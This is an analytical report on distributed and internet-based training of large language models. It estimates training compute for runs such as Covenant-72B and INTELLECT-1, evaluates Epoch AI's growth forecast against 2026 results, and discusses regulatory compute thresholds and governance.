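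Reddy measures how accurately an update arrives by its signal-to-distortion ratio:

SDR = ‖u‖² / ‖û − u‖²

Here u is the update a site sent, û is the update that arrived, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared values. On a small test problem, the loss rose by less than 1% if the SDR was at least about 50, or 17 decibels. Sending 5 bits per value was enough to reach that SDR.

A fibre carries many wavelengths of light at once, and each is a separate channel. The number of update values that one wavelength carries is:

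values per second = symbols per second × bits per symbol / bits per value

Take a link of 1,000 km. The transmitter sends 130 billion symbols per second, and each carries about 6.8 usable bits. Every 32 values share one 8-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit to each, so a 5-bit value takes 5.25 bits:

130 billion × 6.8 / 5.25 ≈ 168 billion values per second

With 16-bit values and the usual safety margin, the same wavelength carries 52 billion values per second, so an update for a 100-billion-parameter model would take 1.9 seconds instead of 0.6. Epoch AI assumes nearly the same capacity, at 800 Gb/s per channel, or 50 billion 16-bit values per second.

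Nearly all of the gain comes from sending fewer bits. Training could miss 2% of its rounds without measurable harm, but designing the link for that reliability increased its capacity by only 6%, so an operator has little reason to build a special, less reliable link. In theory, a signal-to-noise ratio of 17 decibels requires only about ½ log₂ 50 ≈ 2.8 bits per value, and perfect coding of both the update and the signal would raise capacity another 2.8-fold.

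The scales must arrive intact because each is shared by 32 values, and one wrong scale can make all 32 enormous. One training run of a 70-million-parameter language model collapsed when one in a million scale bits was wrong. Errors in 1% of the other bits did no visible harm.

The figure of 5 bits comes from a model with only 22,000 parameters. A single bit per value was enough for the language model, but only early in training. In Google's larger experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits were enough and 2 were not, which supports a value between 1 and 5 bits. These results don't show that the 10 GW design could use 5-bit values, because that design exchanges ordinary gradients at every step.

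### Why these runs need a separate trend

Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 2.5 took 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 100 to 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. If both were in one dataset, Google would hold the record for distributed training, and the trend would mostly reflect how much Google spends on chips and how much it chooses to publish, however fast internet runs grew. Adding one large multi-site run to the end of a series of internet runs would be just as misleading, because it would look like a sudden hundredfold improvement in training over the internet.

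Internet runs grow when compression improves, participants get faster connections, or more people join with better hardware, while an operator can enlarge a multi-site run by buying chips, power and fibre. The links in the 10 GW design are 600,000 times faster than a 10 Gb/s business connection, so the design's feasibility is almost no evidence of what volunteers could train.

Multi-site runs don't form a consistent series either. Google's 12-billion-parameter run was a test of a method, so its size is weak evidence of what the company could have trained that way. Llama 4, and perhaps Gemini 2.5, used buildings so close together that the links between them may be too fast for the training to count as distributed. A dataset therefore needs explicit rules for which runs to include.

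## Building a dataset of distributed runs

Epoch AI based its December 2025 forecast on a survey of more than 100 papers on decentralised training, and published an annotated database of them. Jaeho Lee and Venkat Somala collected the data for the charts.

Many papers on distributed training test a method on small models inside one data centre, several papers can describe the same run, and some runs are described only in a blog post. Building a dataset of runs therefore means identifying the runs, deciding which ones count, and recording a date and training compute for each. The size of the largest run in the dataset can differ by a factor of thousands depending on the rules used.

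### What Epoch AI discloses

In the article, Epoch AI names INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model as the three largest pre-training runs. It puts them between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP and lists INTELLECT-2 separately as the largest reinforcement learning run. The article does not describe the database's fields, explain which runs qualify, or list the values behind its growth estimate. Epoch AI's catalogue of public datasets includes ones on AI models, chips and data centres, but not this database.

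The range is hard to reproduce from public figures. INTELLECT-1 accounts for the lower end. Consilience had used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP after 1.2 trillion tokens, and would have needed about 2.5 trillion to reach the upper end. Epoch AI's figure for the Protocol Model is probably too high, unless it meant another run. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 1.25 trillion tokens to reach even 6 × 10²² FLOP. Pluralis trained it on 64 L4 GPUs, each with a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30% of that speed, the run would have taken ten months.

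Epoch AI documents the rules for its general database of AI models much better, and they are a reasonable guide to how its staff might treat distributed runs. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires that a model be reliably documented, have a component that learns, and have actually been trained, not only designed. Staff then mark a model as notable if it meets at least one further test, such as 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results or a high training cost.

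Most internet runs would probably fail these further tests. The cost threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Covenant-72B, at roughly $2.7 million, misses it if any earlier model cost more than $270 million. Coverage is also thin at this scale. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. Consilience and Covenant-72B are both just above that level, so finding a trend for internet runs requires a separate search for those runs.

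### What the academic survey records

The survey by Dong and colleagues, last revised in September 2025, sorts research by who owns the machines (community-driven or organisational) and by what the researchers wanted to improve. It lists four aims for community-driven work: less communication, tolerance of unequal machines, tolerance of failures, and lower cost. For each of 17 papers, a table gives the form of parallelism, the largest language model, the hardware, and which of the four aims the researchers had.

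The table is useful for finding methods but not for measuring growth, because it has no columns for training tokens, compute or link speed. Model size alone is a poor guide to the size of a run. The largest entry is a 200-billion-parameter model that the Varuna system ran on 300 low-priority cloud GPUs. The second largest is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the Petals project ran and fine-tuned over the internet but did not pre-train.

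The number of machines is no better a measure. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that 50 RTX 3080 graphics cards have about the same throughput as four H100s.

A dataset of distributed runs should also leave out Llama 3, Dong and colleagues' main example of organisational training. Meta used a scheduler that assigns jobs to data centres around the world, but as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, Meta trained the model in one data centre. Sending a whole job to a distant site doesn't require a fast link between sites.

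### Which runs to count

**Slow links.** Separating internet runs from multi-site runs and recording each run's link speed is more practical than defining slow links by a single speed limit, because any limit gives odd results. A 1 Gb/s limit would exclude Covenant-72B, the largest internet run, whose participants probably downloaded at 4.3 Gb/s or more. A 10 Gb/s limit would include Covenant-72B and Google's four-region test but exclude Core Automation's run, which used a 25 Gb/s link over about 14,500 km.

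Some multi-site runs are hard to classify. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* adds Gemini 1.5 to the models trained in several data centres, but the distances between the sites are not public.

Researchers often test methods for slow links inside a single data centre, where they can control the conditions. Some of these tests are large. Google's 5-billion-parameter model for Decoupled DiLoCo took about 3 × 10²² FLOP to train, half as much as INTELLECT-1, but the failures in the experiment were simulated. Such a run belongs in a separate category because it is good evidence of how a method affects quality but much weaker evidence that anyone can assemble that much computing power over slow links.

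**Pre-training or later stages.** INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a finished model that Prime Intellect's contributors had no part in training. Under the general rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a model's training compute includes the compute used to train any model it builds on, and fine-tuning compute also goes in its own column. Alibaba trained the model underlying QwQ-32B on up to 18 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the compute of Covenant-72B.

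The compute for the part they did do can be roughly estimated. The trainer processed 4,096 answers per round. If an answer has 10,000 tokens, that takes 6 × 32 billion × 41 million ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the contributors' larger share brings the total to about 4.3 × 10¹⁹. One pass through all 285,000 problems, at 256 per round, would then take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.4% of the base model's compute.

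When Epoch AI counted models above compute thresholds, it used a different rule and did not count post-trained models separately. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model. INTELLECT-2 would therefore not get its own entry under this rule, though it would be a very large entry under Epoch AI's other rule.

The 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP figure for Consilience comes from a checkpoint of an unfinished run. Leaving out unfinished runs would discard real work, but entering their planned size would be worse. For Pluralis-8B, which stopped early, the planned token count would be 2.6 times too high. It is best to enter the tokens processed by a stated date and update the record later.

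The table gives the largest run that a compiler would have found at the end of December 2025 under progressively broader rules:

| Runs included | Largest run | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished internet pre-training | INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Unfinished runs too | Consilience or Covenant-72B | 2.9–4.8 × 10²³ |
| Reinforcement learning too, with the base model | INTELLECT-2 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
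| Multi-site runs too | Gemini 2.5 | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ |

The last row is about 800 to 8,000 times the first.

**All runs or only records.** To study growth at the frontier, Epoch AI dropped fine-tuned models and kept only those that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out. This left 63 models, and using the top 5 or the top 15 instead made no significant difference. A dataset of internet runs is too small for a top-ten cutoff. Keeping only record-setting runs would leave sahajBERT, INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B, and would omit the three runs from 2026, each of which used 6% or less of Covenant-72B's compute.

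**The date.** In its general database, Epoch AI uses the date of publication, announcement or release. If staff know only the month, they enter the 15th, and if they know only the year, they enter 1 July. For internet runs, the delay between start and publication can be long relative to how fast compute grows. Covenant-72B started on 12 September 2025, but its paper came out in 2026, at least three and a half months later. If compute grows 20-fold a year, it grows by a factor of about 2.5 over that delay. Start dates are better for studying what organisers were able to attempt, and end dates for what they completed. Mixing the two adds noise to a short series.

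### Two ways to estimate compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. A compiler can count the operations from the model's design and the amount of data, which for language models usually means the 6ND rule. Alternatively, the compiler can start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × model FLOP utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak speed that goes into training the model. Developers rarely publish it. Epoch AI's general database has a value for only 63 of 3,731 models, so people compiling a dataset usually have to assume one. Because of this, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. It gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large distributed training runs.

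The two methods can agree closely. For Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI multiplied 1.72 million GPU-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 40% to get 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6ND rule gives 8.4 × 10²³, which is 9% more.

Several features of distributed runs can mislead either method:

- **Shared layers.** sahajBERT stores about 18 million parameters but uses a design, ALBERT, that applies the same parameters in each of its 24 layers. Every token therefore takes as much computing as in an ordinary model with about 300 million parameters. Entering 18 million for N makes the result about 17 times too low. Because sahajBERT is the earliest run in the series, this mistake would make growth look much faster than it was.
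- **Missing batch sizes.** For the 15-billion-parameter test run by Nous Research, the published figure is 11,000 steps. With batches of 2 to 10 million tokens, that could mean anything from 2 × 10²¹ to 1 × 10²² FLOP.
- **The wrong kind of utilisation.** Reports on distributed runs often give compute utilisation, the share of time that the chips are not waiting for the network. For Covenant-72B it was 94.5%. In the hardware formula, this number would give an estimate nearly five times too high.
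- **Number format.** A B200 chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If a developer doesn't name the format, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic for chips with special hardware for it.

Even a careful count leaves some error. Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP for Pluralis-8B, 20% more than the 6ND rule gives.

### Both methods applied to Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues give 72.75 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives:

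6 × 72.75 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The rule omits the compute used for attention, which adds 2–4% at this model's short sequence length of 2,048 tokens. The later fine-tuning on 14.8 billion tokens adds another 1.3%.

The second calculation starts from the batch sizes and the timing of each round:

- **Tokens per participant per round:** 192 sequences × 2,048 tokens × 30 steps ≈ 11.8 million.
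- **Tokens per round:** 11.8 million × 16.9 participants ≈ 199 million.
- **Number of rounds:** 1.1 trillion / 199 million ≈ 5,500.
- **Duration:** 5,500 rounds × 21.2 minutes ≈ 81 days, or 7.0 million seconds.
- **Throughput:** 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP / 7.0 million seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
- **Peak speed:** 16.9 participants × 8 chips × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- **Utilisation:** 6.9 × 10¹⁶ / 3.0 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 23%.

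That agrees with the 24% found earlier for the computing time alone. The figure is below the typical range but believable, since some participants may have finished before their fixed 20-minute window ended.

This is not an independent estimate of the compute, because the organisers' token count is based on the same target batch size. An independent check would need measured chip speeds or billing records.

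The final checkpoint came after 6,190 rounds, 12% more than the 5,500 calculated here, so the published numbers don't all fit together. At 199 million tokens a round, 6,190 rounds would have covered 1.23 trillion tokens. The organisers' correction for failed uploads may explain the gap, since it lowers the token count without changing the number of rounds. Without that correction, the training compute would be 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

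It also shows how far off a hardware estimate can be when utilisation is unknown. A compiler who assumed the typical 30–50% utilisation over all 6,190 rounds, or 91 days, would get 7 × 10²³ to 12 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 1.5 to 2.5 times the counted value. The error grows if the compiler uses calendar time and includes participants whose updates the validator rejected. Epoch AI described the run as still under way on 29 December 2025, 108 days after it began. The estimate rises to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3.4 times the counted value, if the compiler uses 108 days, the average of 24.4 active participants and 40% utilisation.

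Epoch AI gives each record in its general database a 90% confidence interval, which spans a factor of 3 either way for records labelled "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Records based on reported parameters and tokens count as "confident". The last hardware estimate would fall just outside the "confident" interval.

Rejected updates also mean that compute can be counted in two ways. If all 24.4 active participants did the full amount of work, their chips performed about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, of which 4.8 × 10²³ went into the model. The smaller number is the right one for comparing models, while the larger is a better measure of how much computing power the network attracted.

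The same arithmetic suggests an error in the forecast's inputs. Epoch AI gives an effective throughput of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B. That is 13 times the value calculated here, and at that speed the run would have taken about six days. It is also twice the combined peak 16-bit speed of the active participants' chips. With 8-bit numbers, 200 B200s (25 participants with eight each) have a peak speed of exactly 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so Epoch AI may have used a theoretical peak instead of effective throughput.

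### Biases in the data

The record of internet runs covers nine pre-training runs by six organisers. Pluralis ran three of the runs. Two of the nine lack the figures needed for the 6ND rule. The record has no runs between sahajBERT in 2021 and INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, so any trend line across those years depends heavily on the estimate for one small early model. The runs are also not independent, because each team builds on its own earlier system and often on its rivals' published methods.

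Organisers have little reason to publish failures. Macrocosmos disclosed the collapse of its open run, but other failed runs may have gone unreported. Such omissions would distort estimates of the next large run's chance of success more than the trend in record sizes, because a run that collapses early rarely sets a record.

Recent runs may also be missing. Epoch AI adds the most prominent models to its general database within days, but less prominent ones can take months. An apparent slowdown at the end of the series could therefore be partly due to delays in reporting.

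Nearly all the figures come from the organisations that ran the training. These organisations compete for investors, participants and, in some cases, buyers of a cryptocurrency token, so they benefit from calling a run the largest. Lidin and colleagues make that claim for Covenant-72B, and the published figures support it. They also released intermediate and final checkpoints, which outsiders can use to test the model and verify its number of parameters, but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

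Benchmark scores offer a rough external check on reported compute, because models trained with more compute usually score higher. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its capabilities index, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which used a similar amount of compute. Epoch AI presents this as evidence that slow links did only modest harm. The same comparison cannot confirm the reported compute, because a low score could mean either that the organisers overstated the compute or that the method wasted it. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, so its score on that benchmark cannot be used to estimate its compute.

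### A template record

The record below keeps disputed choices in separate fields, so readers can apply different rules without collecting the data again. The last column gives the values for Covenant-72B.

| Field | What to enter | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of run | Internet, multi-site or simulated links | Internet |
| Stage | Pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Pre-training |
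| Base model | Name and compute, never added to the run's own | None |
| Status | Finished, running, stopped or failed, with the date of the check | Finished (December 2026) |
| Dates | Start, end and publication | 12 September 2025; mid-December 2025 or later; 2026 |
| Parameters | Stored, and used for each token | 72.7 billion for both |
| Tokens | Processed so far, not planned | About 1.1 trillion (organisers' estimate) |
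| Compute by counting | 6ND, corrected for shared layers or inactive experts | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Hardware | Chips in use, number format and peak speed | 135 B200s on average; 16-bit (assumed); 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each |
| Model FLOP utilisation | Value, and whether measured, assumed or derived | 20–24%, derived |
| Compute by hardware | Chips × time × peak speed × utilisation | 7–12 × 10²³ FLOP, if utilisation was 30–50% |
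| Rejected work | Compute that never reached the model | Up to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Link speed | Stated, and implied by the timings | 0.5 Gb/s stated, 4.3 Gb/s implied (download) |
| Method | Algorithm, H and compression | SparseLoCo, H = 30, 146x |
| Participants | Average number, admission rule and organiser's own share | 16.9 contributing, 24.4 active; open; share not published |
| Evidence | Who reported the figures, and what outsiders can check | Organisers' paper; public checkpoints |
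| Likely range | Lowest and highest plausible compute, with the reason | 4.8–5.4 × 10²³ FLOP; uncertain token count |

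## Extrapolating the growth of training compute

A forecaster can use the date and training compute of each run to estimate how fast compute is growing, then extend the trend. Epoch AI did this in December 2025 and estimated that the training compute of internet runs was growing about 20x a year. That estimate can now be checked against the runs of 2026.

### Fitting a growth rate

If compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the runs lie on a straight line:

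log₁₀ C = a + b × t

growth per year = 10^b

Here C is training compute and t is the date in years. A slope of b = 1 means tenfold growth a year. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. With y for log₁₀ C and bars for means, its slope is:

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The last three record-setting internet runs make a small example, with the two latest dated by when training began:

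| Run | Date | Compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ C |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024.9 | 6.0 × 10²² | 22.78 |
| Consilience | 2025.4 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 23.46 |
| Covenant-72B | 2025.7 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 23.68 |

- The means are t̄ = 2025.33 and ȳ = 23.31.
- The top of the fraction is about 0.377 and the bottom about 0.327.
- The slope is 0.377 / 0.327 ≈ 1.15, and 10^1.15 ≈ 14x a year.

The line passes close to all three points, but three points give only a very imprecise estimate of the true rate. The standard 90% confidence interval for this fit runs from 1.2x to about 170x a year.

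The estimated growth rate also depends heavily on choices that look minor. Dating Covenant-72B by its paper, in March 2026, lowers the rate from 14x to 4.5x a year. If the fit includes all seven internet runs since INTELLECT-1 that have a compute figure, the trend becomes a decline of more than eightfold a year, because most of the later runs were small tests.

Forecasters therefore have to decide which runs represent the frontier. For centralised training, Epoch AI has used models that were among the five largest when they came out. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* uses the running maximum, which counts only new records and so never falls. The choice matters less here because there are dozens of large models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fits a line to frontier models and finds growth of 4.8x a year, close to Epoch AI's usual figure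 of 5x.

A simpler method uses only the first and last runs:

growth per year = (last compute / first compute)^(1 / years between them)

This makes the rate very sensitive to an error in either run. Least squares has a similar weakness if one early run is far from the rest, as sahajBERT is, because a distant point has the most influence on the slope.

### The forecast of December 2025

Epoch AI reported that the compute of decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, "for an implied growth rate of about 20x/year". The largest centralised runs were growing 5x a year and used roughly 1,000 times as much compute. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, or mid-2031.

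Epoch AI did not predict that this would happen. It thought that the fast growth could last another 3 to 6 years, given how much computing power such networks might attract, and concluded that they were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. But it did present 20x a year as the current rate of growth, and that figure is hard to reconcile with the 600,000-fold rise:

| Length of the series | Growth per year |
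|---|---|
| 4.4 years | 20x |
| 5 years | 14x |
| 5.5 years | 11x |
| 6 years | 9x |

A series that began in 2020 and ended in December 2025 would be at least five years long. A 4.4-year series ending then would have begun in mid-2021, about when sahajBERT came out, so Epoch AI may have started there and used "since 2020" loosely. It may also have fitted a line through many runs, and the slope of that line need not match the growth from the first run to the last. Outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right without a list of the runs.

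If sahajBERT is the first run, Epoch AI may also have overlooked its shared layers, which would make the estimate of its compute about 17 times too low. Correcting this would cut the growth rate from 20x to about 11x a year, even if growth is measured over 4.4 years.

The growth figure for centralised runs is better supported. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute among the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that would take 5.7 years, which is a plausible length for the series. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x for annual growth.

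### When the two trends would meet

The time needed to catch up depends on the gap and on the ratio of the two growth rates:

years = log(gap) / log(internet growth / centralised growth)

If training compute grows 20x a year for internet runs and 5x a year for the largest runs, a 1,000x gap shrinks by a factor of 4 each year and closes in 5.0 years. Epoch AI's estimate of five and a half years probably reflects a less rounded gap. xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run at the time, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,700 times as much as Consilience, and a gap of that size would close in 5.4 years.

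The table shows the number of years needed to close a 1,000x gap:

| Growth of internet runs | Centralised 4x | Centralised 5x | Centralised 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20x | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 14x | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 11x | 6.8 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| 5x | 31 | Never | Never |

At 12x, near the middle of the range for a series of 5 to 5.5 years, internet runs narrow the gap by a factor of 2.4 a year and need about 8 years to close it. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore matters much more than uncertainty about the gap, because doubling the gap adds only half a year at a relative rate of 4x and 0.8 years at 2.4x.

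The calculation also requires both trends to continue to a very large scale. After five years of growing 5x a year, the largest centralised run would take about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. In an earlier study of power, chips, data and delays, Epoch AI estimated that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, an eighth of that size, would be feasible by 2030. Centralised growth might therefore slow first. The two trends would then meet sooner, but only if internet runs kept growing 20x a year up to that scale.

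### How the forecast did in 2026

Covenant-72B used 8 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and its paper came out about 16 months after INTELLECT-1's release, so compute grew by 8^(12/16) ≈ 4.8x a year. At the forecast rate of 20x a year, it would have grown 54-fold in the same period. Measured from the start of one run to the start of the other, about 11 months, growth was roughly 10x a year, half the forecast rate.

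Extending the trend from March 2026, when Lidin and colleagues published the Covenant-72B paper, gives these values for December 2026:

| Growth per year | Expected largest internet run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20x | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 14x | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 11x | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 5x | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

No known training run over the internet came near any of these projections. The largest since then is Pluralis-8B, for which Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. That is a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's compute and less than a hundredth of what the 20x trend implies.

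Nine months is a short test of the trend, though. More than three years passed between sahajBERT and INTELLECT-1 without a new record, and long-run average growth was still very high. A larger run may be under way or unpublished. But time without a new record counts against the trend. If Covenant-72B is still the largest run, average growth since INTELLECT-1 has fallen to 2.7x a year. Similarly, an average of 20x a year over 4.4 years falls to about 12x a year if no new record is set in the following year.

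Growth in the largest centralised runs seems to have slowed as well. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's data, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1.9 times Grok 4's compute, 14 months after Grok 4 came out. Growth of 5x a year would have produced a run of about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so there may be larger runs that outsiders can't count.

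Even with this slowdown, internet runs did not catch up. At the end of 2025, the largest known centralised run had used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. A year later, the largest known run had used about 2,000 times as much. If Epoch AI's two trends had held, the gap would have shrunk to about 250x.

### A comparison with Marin 535B

Frontier companies are a demanding standard for projects that rely on volunteers or small payments. Marin 535B is a closer comparison, because a small team at the organisation Open Athena trained it openly, in a single cluster. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that the model finished pre-training on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. With 23 billion active parameters, the 6ND rule gives:

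6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the run was planned to use 18.75 trillion tokens and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule probably gives a slightly low estimate.

Marin 535B took about 5.2 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and the number of chips explains essentially the whole difference. Marin 535B trained on 768 GB200 chips for about 80 days. Covenant-72B trained on an average of 135 contributing chips of the same generation for about 81 days, if its token count is right. Marin 535B therefore used 5.7 times as many chips for about the same time. Slow links may still have slowed Covenant-72B, since it is a dense model, and dense models are usually easier to run efficiently than mixture-of-experts models like Marin 535B.

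Marin's history also shows why a trend through a few records is unreliable. The new run used 20 times as much compute as the team's largest earlier run described by Dial, which took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says the team had grown to ten full-time staff, but the main reason for the jump was access to far more chips. An internet project could return to the 20x trend in a single run if it secured a similar supply, or fall further behind if it lost its largest contributors.

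### When internet runs would cross regulatory thresholds

Laws that single out large models often do so by training compute. Epoch AI notes that the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risks. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Marin has already exceeded, is a useful earlier marker.

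Covenant-72B is about 2, 21 and 208 times below these three levels. The first three rows below extend the trend from its paper in March 2026. The last three assume that its record still stands in December 2026 and that growth resumes then:

| Growth starts from | Growth per year | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 20x | June 2026 | March 2027 | December 2027 |
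| March 2026 | 11x | June 2026 | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| March 2026 | 5x | August 2026 | January 2028 | July 2029 |
| December 2026 | 20x | March 2027 | December 2027 | September 2028 |
| December 2026 | 11x | March 2027 | March 2028 | February 2029 |
| December 2026 | 5x | May 2027 | October 2028 | March 2030 |

The projections in the first three rows are already wrong, because no known internet run had reached 10²⁴ FLOP by August 2026. Those in the later rows are more reliable, but they still depend on growth resuming immediately.

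The dates for crossing a fixed threshold vary much less than the catch-up date, because centralised runs keep growing. Even at 5x a year, internet runs would cross 10²⁶ FLOP by about 2030, but they would never catch up with centralised runs growing at the same rate.

Many centrally trained models will probably be above that level by then. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2030, it projected 61 models in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one.

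For that projection, Epoch AI separately forecast spending on hardware, chip performance per dollar and the length of training runs, then varied the most uncertain inputs between scenarios. This method is sounder than extending a single trend line. A similar forecast for training runs over the internet would start from how many chips contributors might supply and for how long.

### What this means for governance

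The largest training run over the internet so far used a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold, so the immediate question for governments is whether they could still apply such rules if these runs grew. Epoch AI argues that if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centres, decentralised projects limit the scale of models that regulation can affect.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a different risk, which doesn't require a public network. A developer could split one run between several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job, a practice called "compute structuring". Training methods that synchronise infrequently make this easier. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide a run could make the timing irregular. Providers would have to share information to recognise the pattern.

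The same paper warns that if a network has no central operator, a government could have nobody to order to stop. Current runs are far from that because they have points of control. Covenant-72B depended on a leading validator, and Pluralis could refuse to renew a machine's pass. A future system might remove such controls.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about losing track of frontier training are overstated, because few companies own enough chips. Cloud companies also record how much computing power their clients use and how much data they send, so they know who is renting large amounts. Their argument is convincing for multi-site runs. It also applies to Covenant-72B more than it would to a run on thousands of home computers, because participants probably rented many of their eight-chip servers. It applies less to Pluralis-8B, which used mostly consumer cards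 but one-fifteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B.

Based on the 2026 results, governments have more time than the 20x forecast implied, but they still need to prepare. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests judging these networks by the extra risk they create compared with other ways of obtaining a capable model. If the networks stay well behind the frontier and society has time to build defences, intervention may be unnecessary. The paper also predicts that large companies will adopt any training method that proves useful, so better algorithms for slow links would not by themselves erase those companies' lead in chips.

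### What compute totals leave out

All these comparisons treat every FLOP as equal. For example, Epoch AI does not adjust for number format, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. More importantly, a developer with better algorithms or data can train an equally good model with far less compute.

Recent evidence suggests that this effect is large. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, as IT之家 reports, and argued that rules should also consider what a model can do. Outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. Such errors are hard to avoid, partly because Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores when developers disclose too little, and this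 method would overstate the compute of an unusually efficient developer.

In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the coding company Magic reports an even larger gain, with a model that predicts text as well as the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro but took about 50 times less compute to train. According to Magic, the training used about half as much compute as GPT-3's, or roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B used three times that much.

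Slow links reduce the quality an internet run gets from each FLOP, but a better recipe can more than make up for this. Hall reports that Marin's mixture-of-experts recipe was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the team's dense recipe, and 3.6 times in practice on Google's older TPU v4 chips. If an internet run with Covenant-72B's compute achieved the full 6.7x and lost a factor of 1.5 to infrequent averaging, it would match a dense, centralised run of about 4.8 × 10²³ × 6.7 / 1.5 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In practice the gain would be smaller, because inactive experts add to the traffic without adding to the computing.

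Published improvements lower the compute needed to reach any given level of ability, including a dangerous one. They do not necessarily narrow the gap with the frontier, because they help every developer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, that assumption fails sooner.

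Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that it depends on where the dangerous capabilities begin. He guessed that one of Anthropic's strongest models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that newer methods have cut the requirement about threefold. If so, matching that model would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, some 200 times as much as Covenant-72B used. His reasoning is sound, even though the numbers are uncertain. A threshold can remain useful if governments lower it as training becomes more efficient.

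Limits could instead apply to what training achieves rather than how much computing it takes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which would automatically reflect both better algorithms and any harm from slow links. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that pre-training loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. This weakness matters particularly for internet runs, because distant machines can share reinforcement learning more easily than any other part of training.

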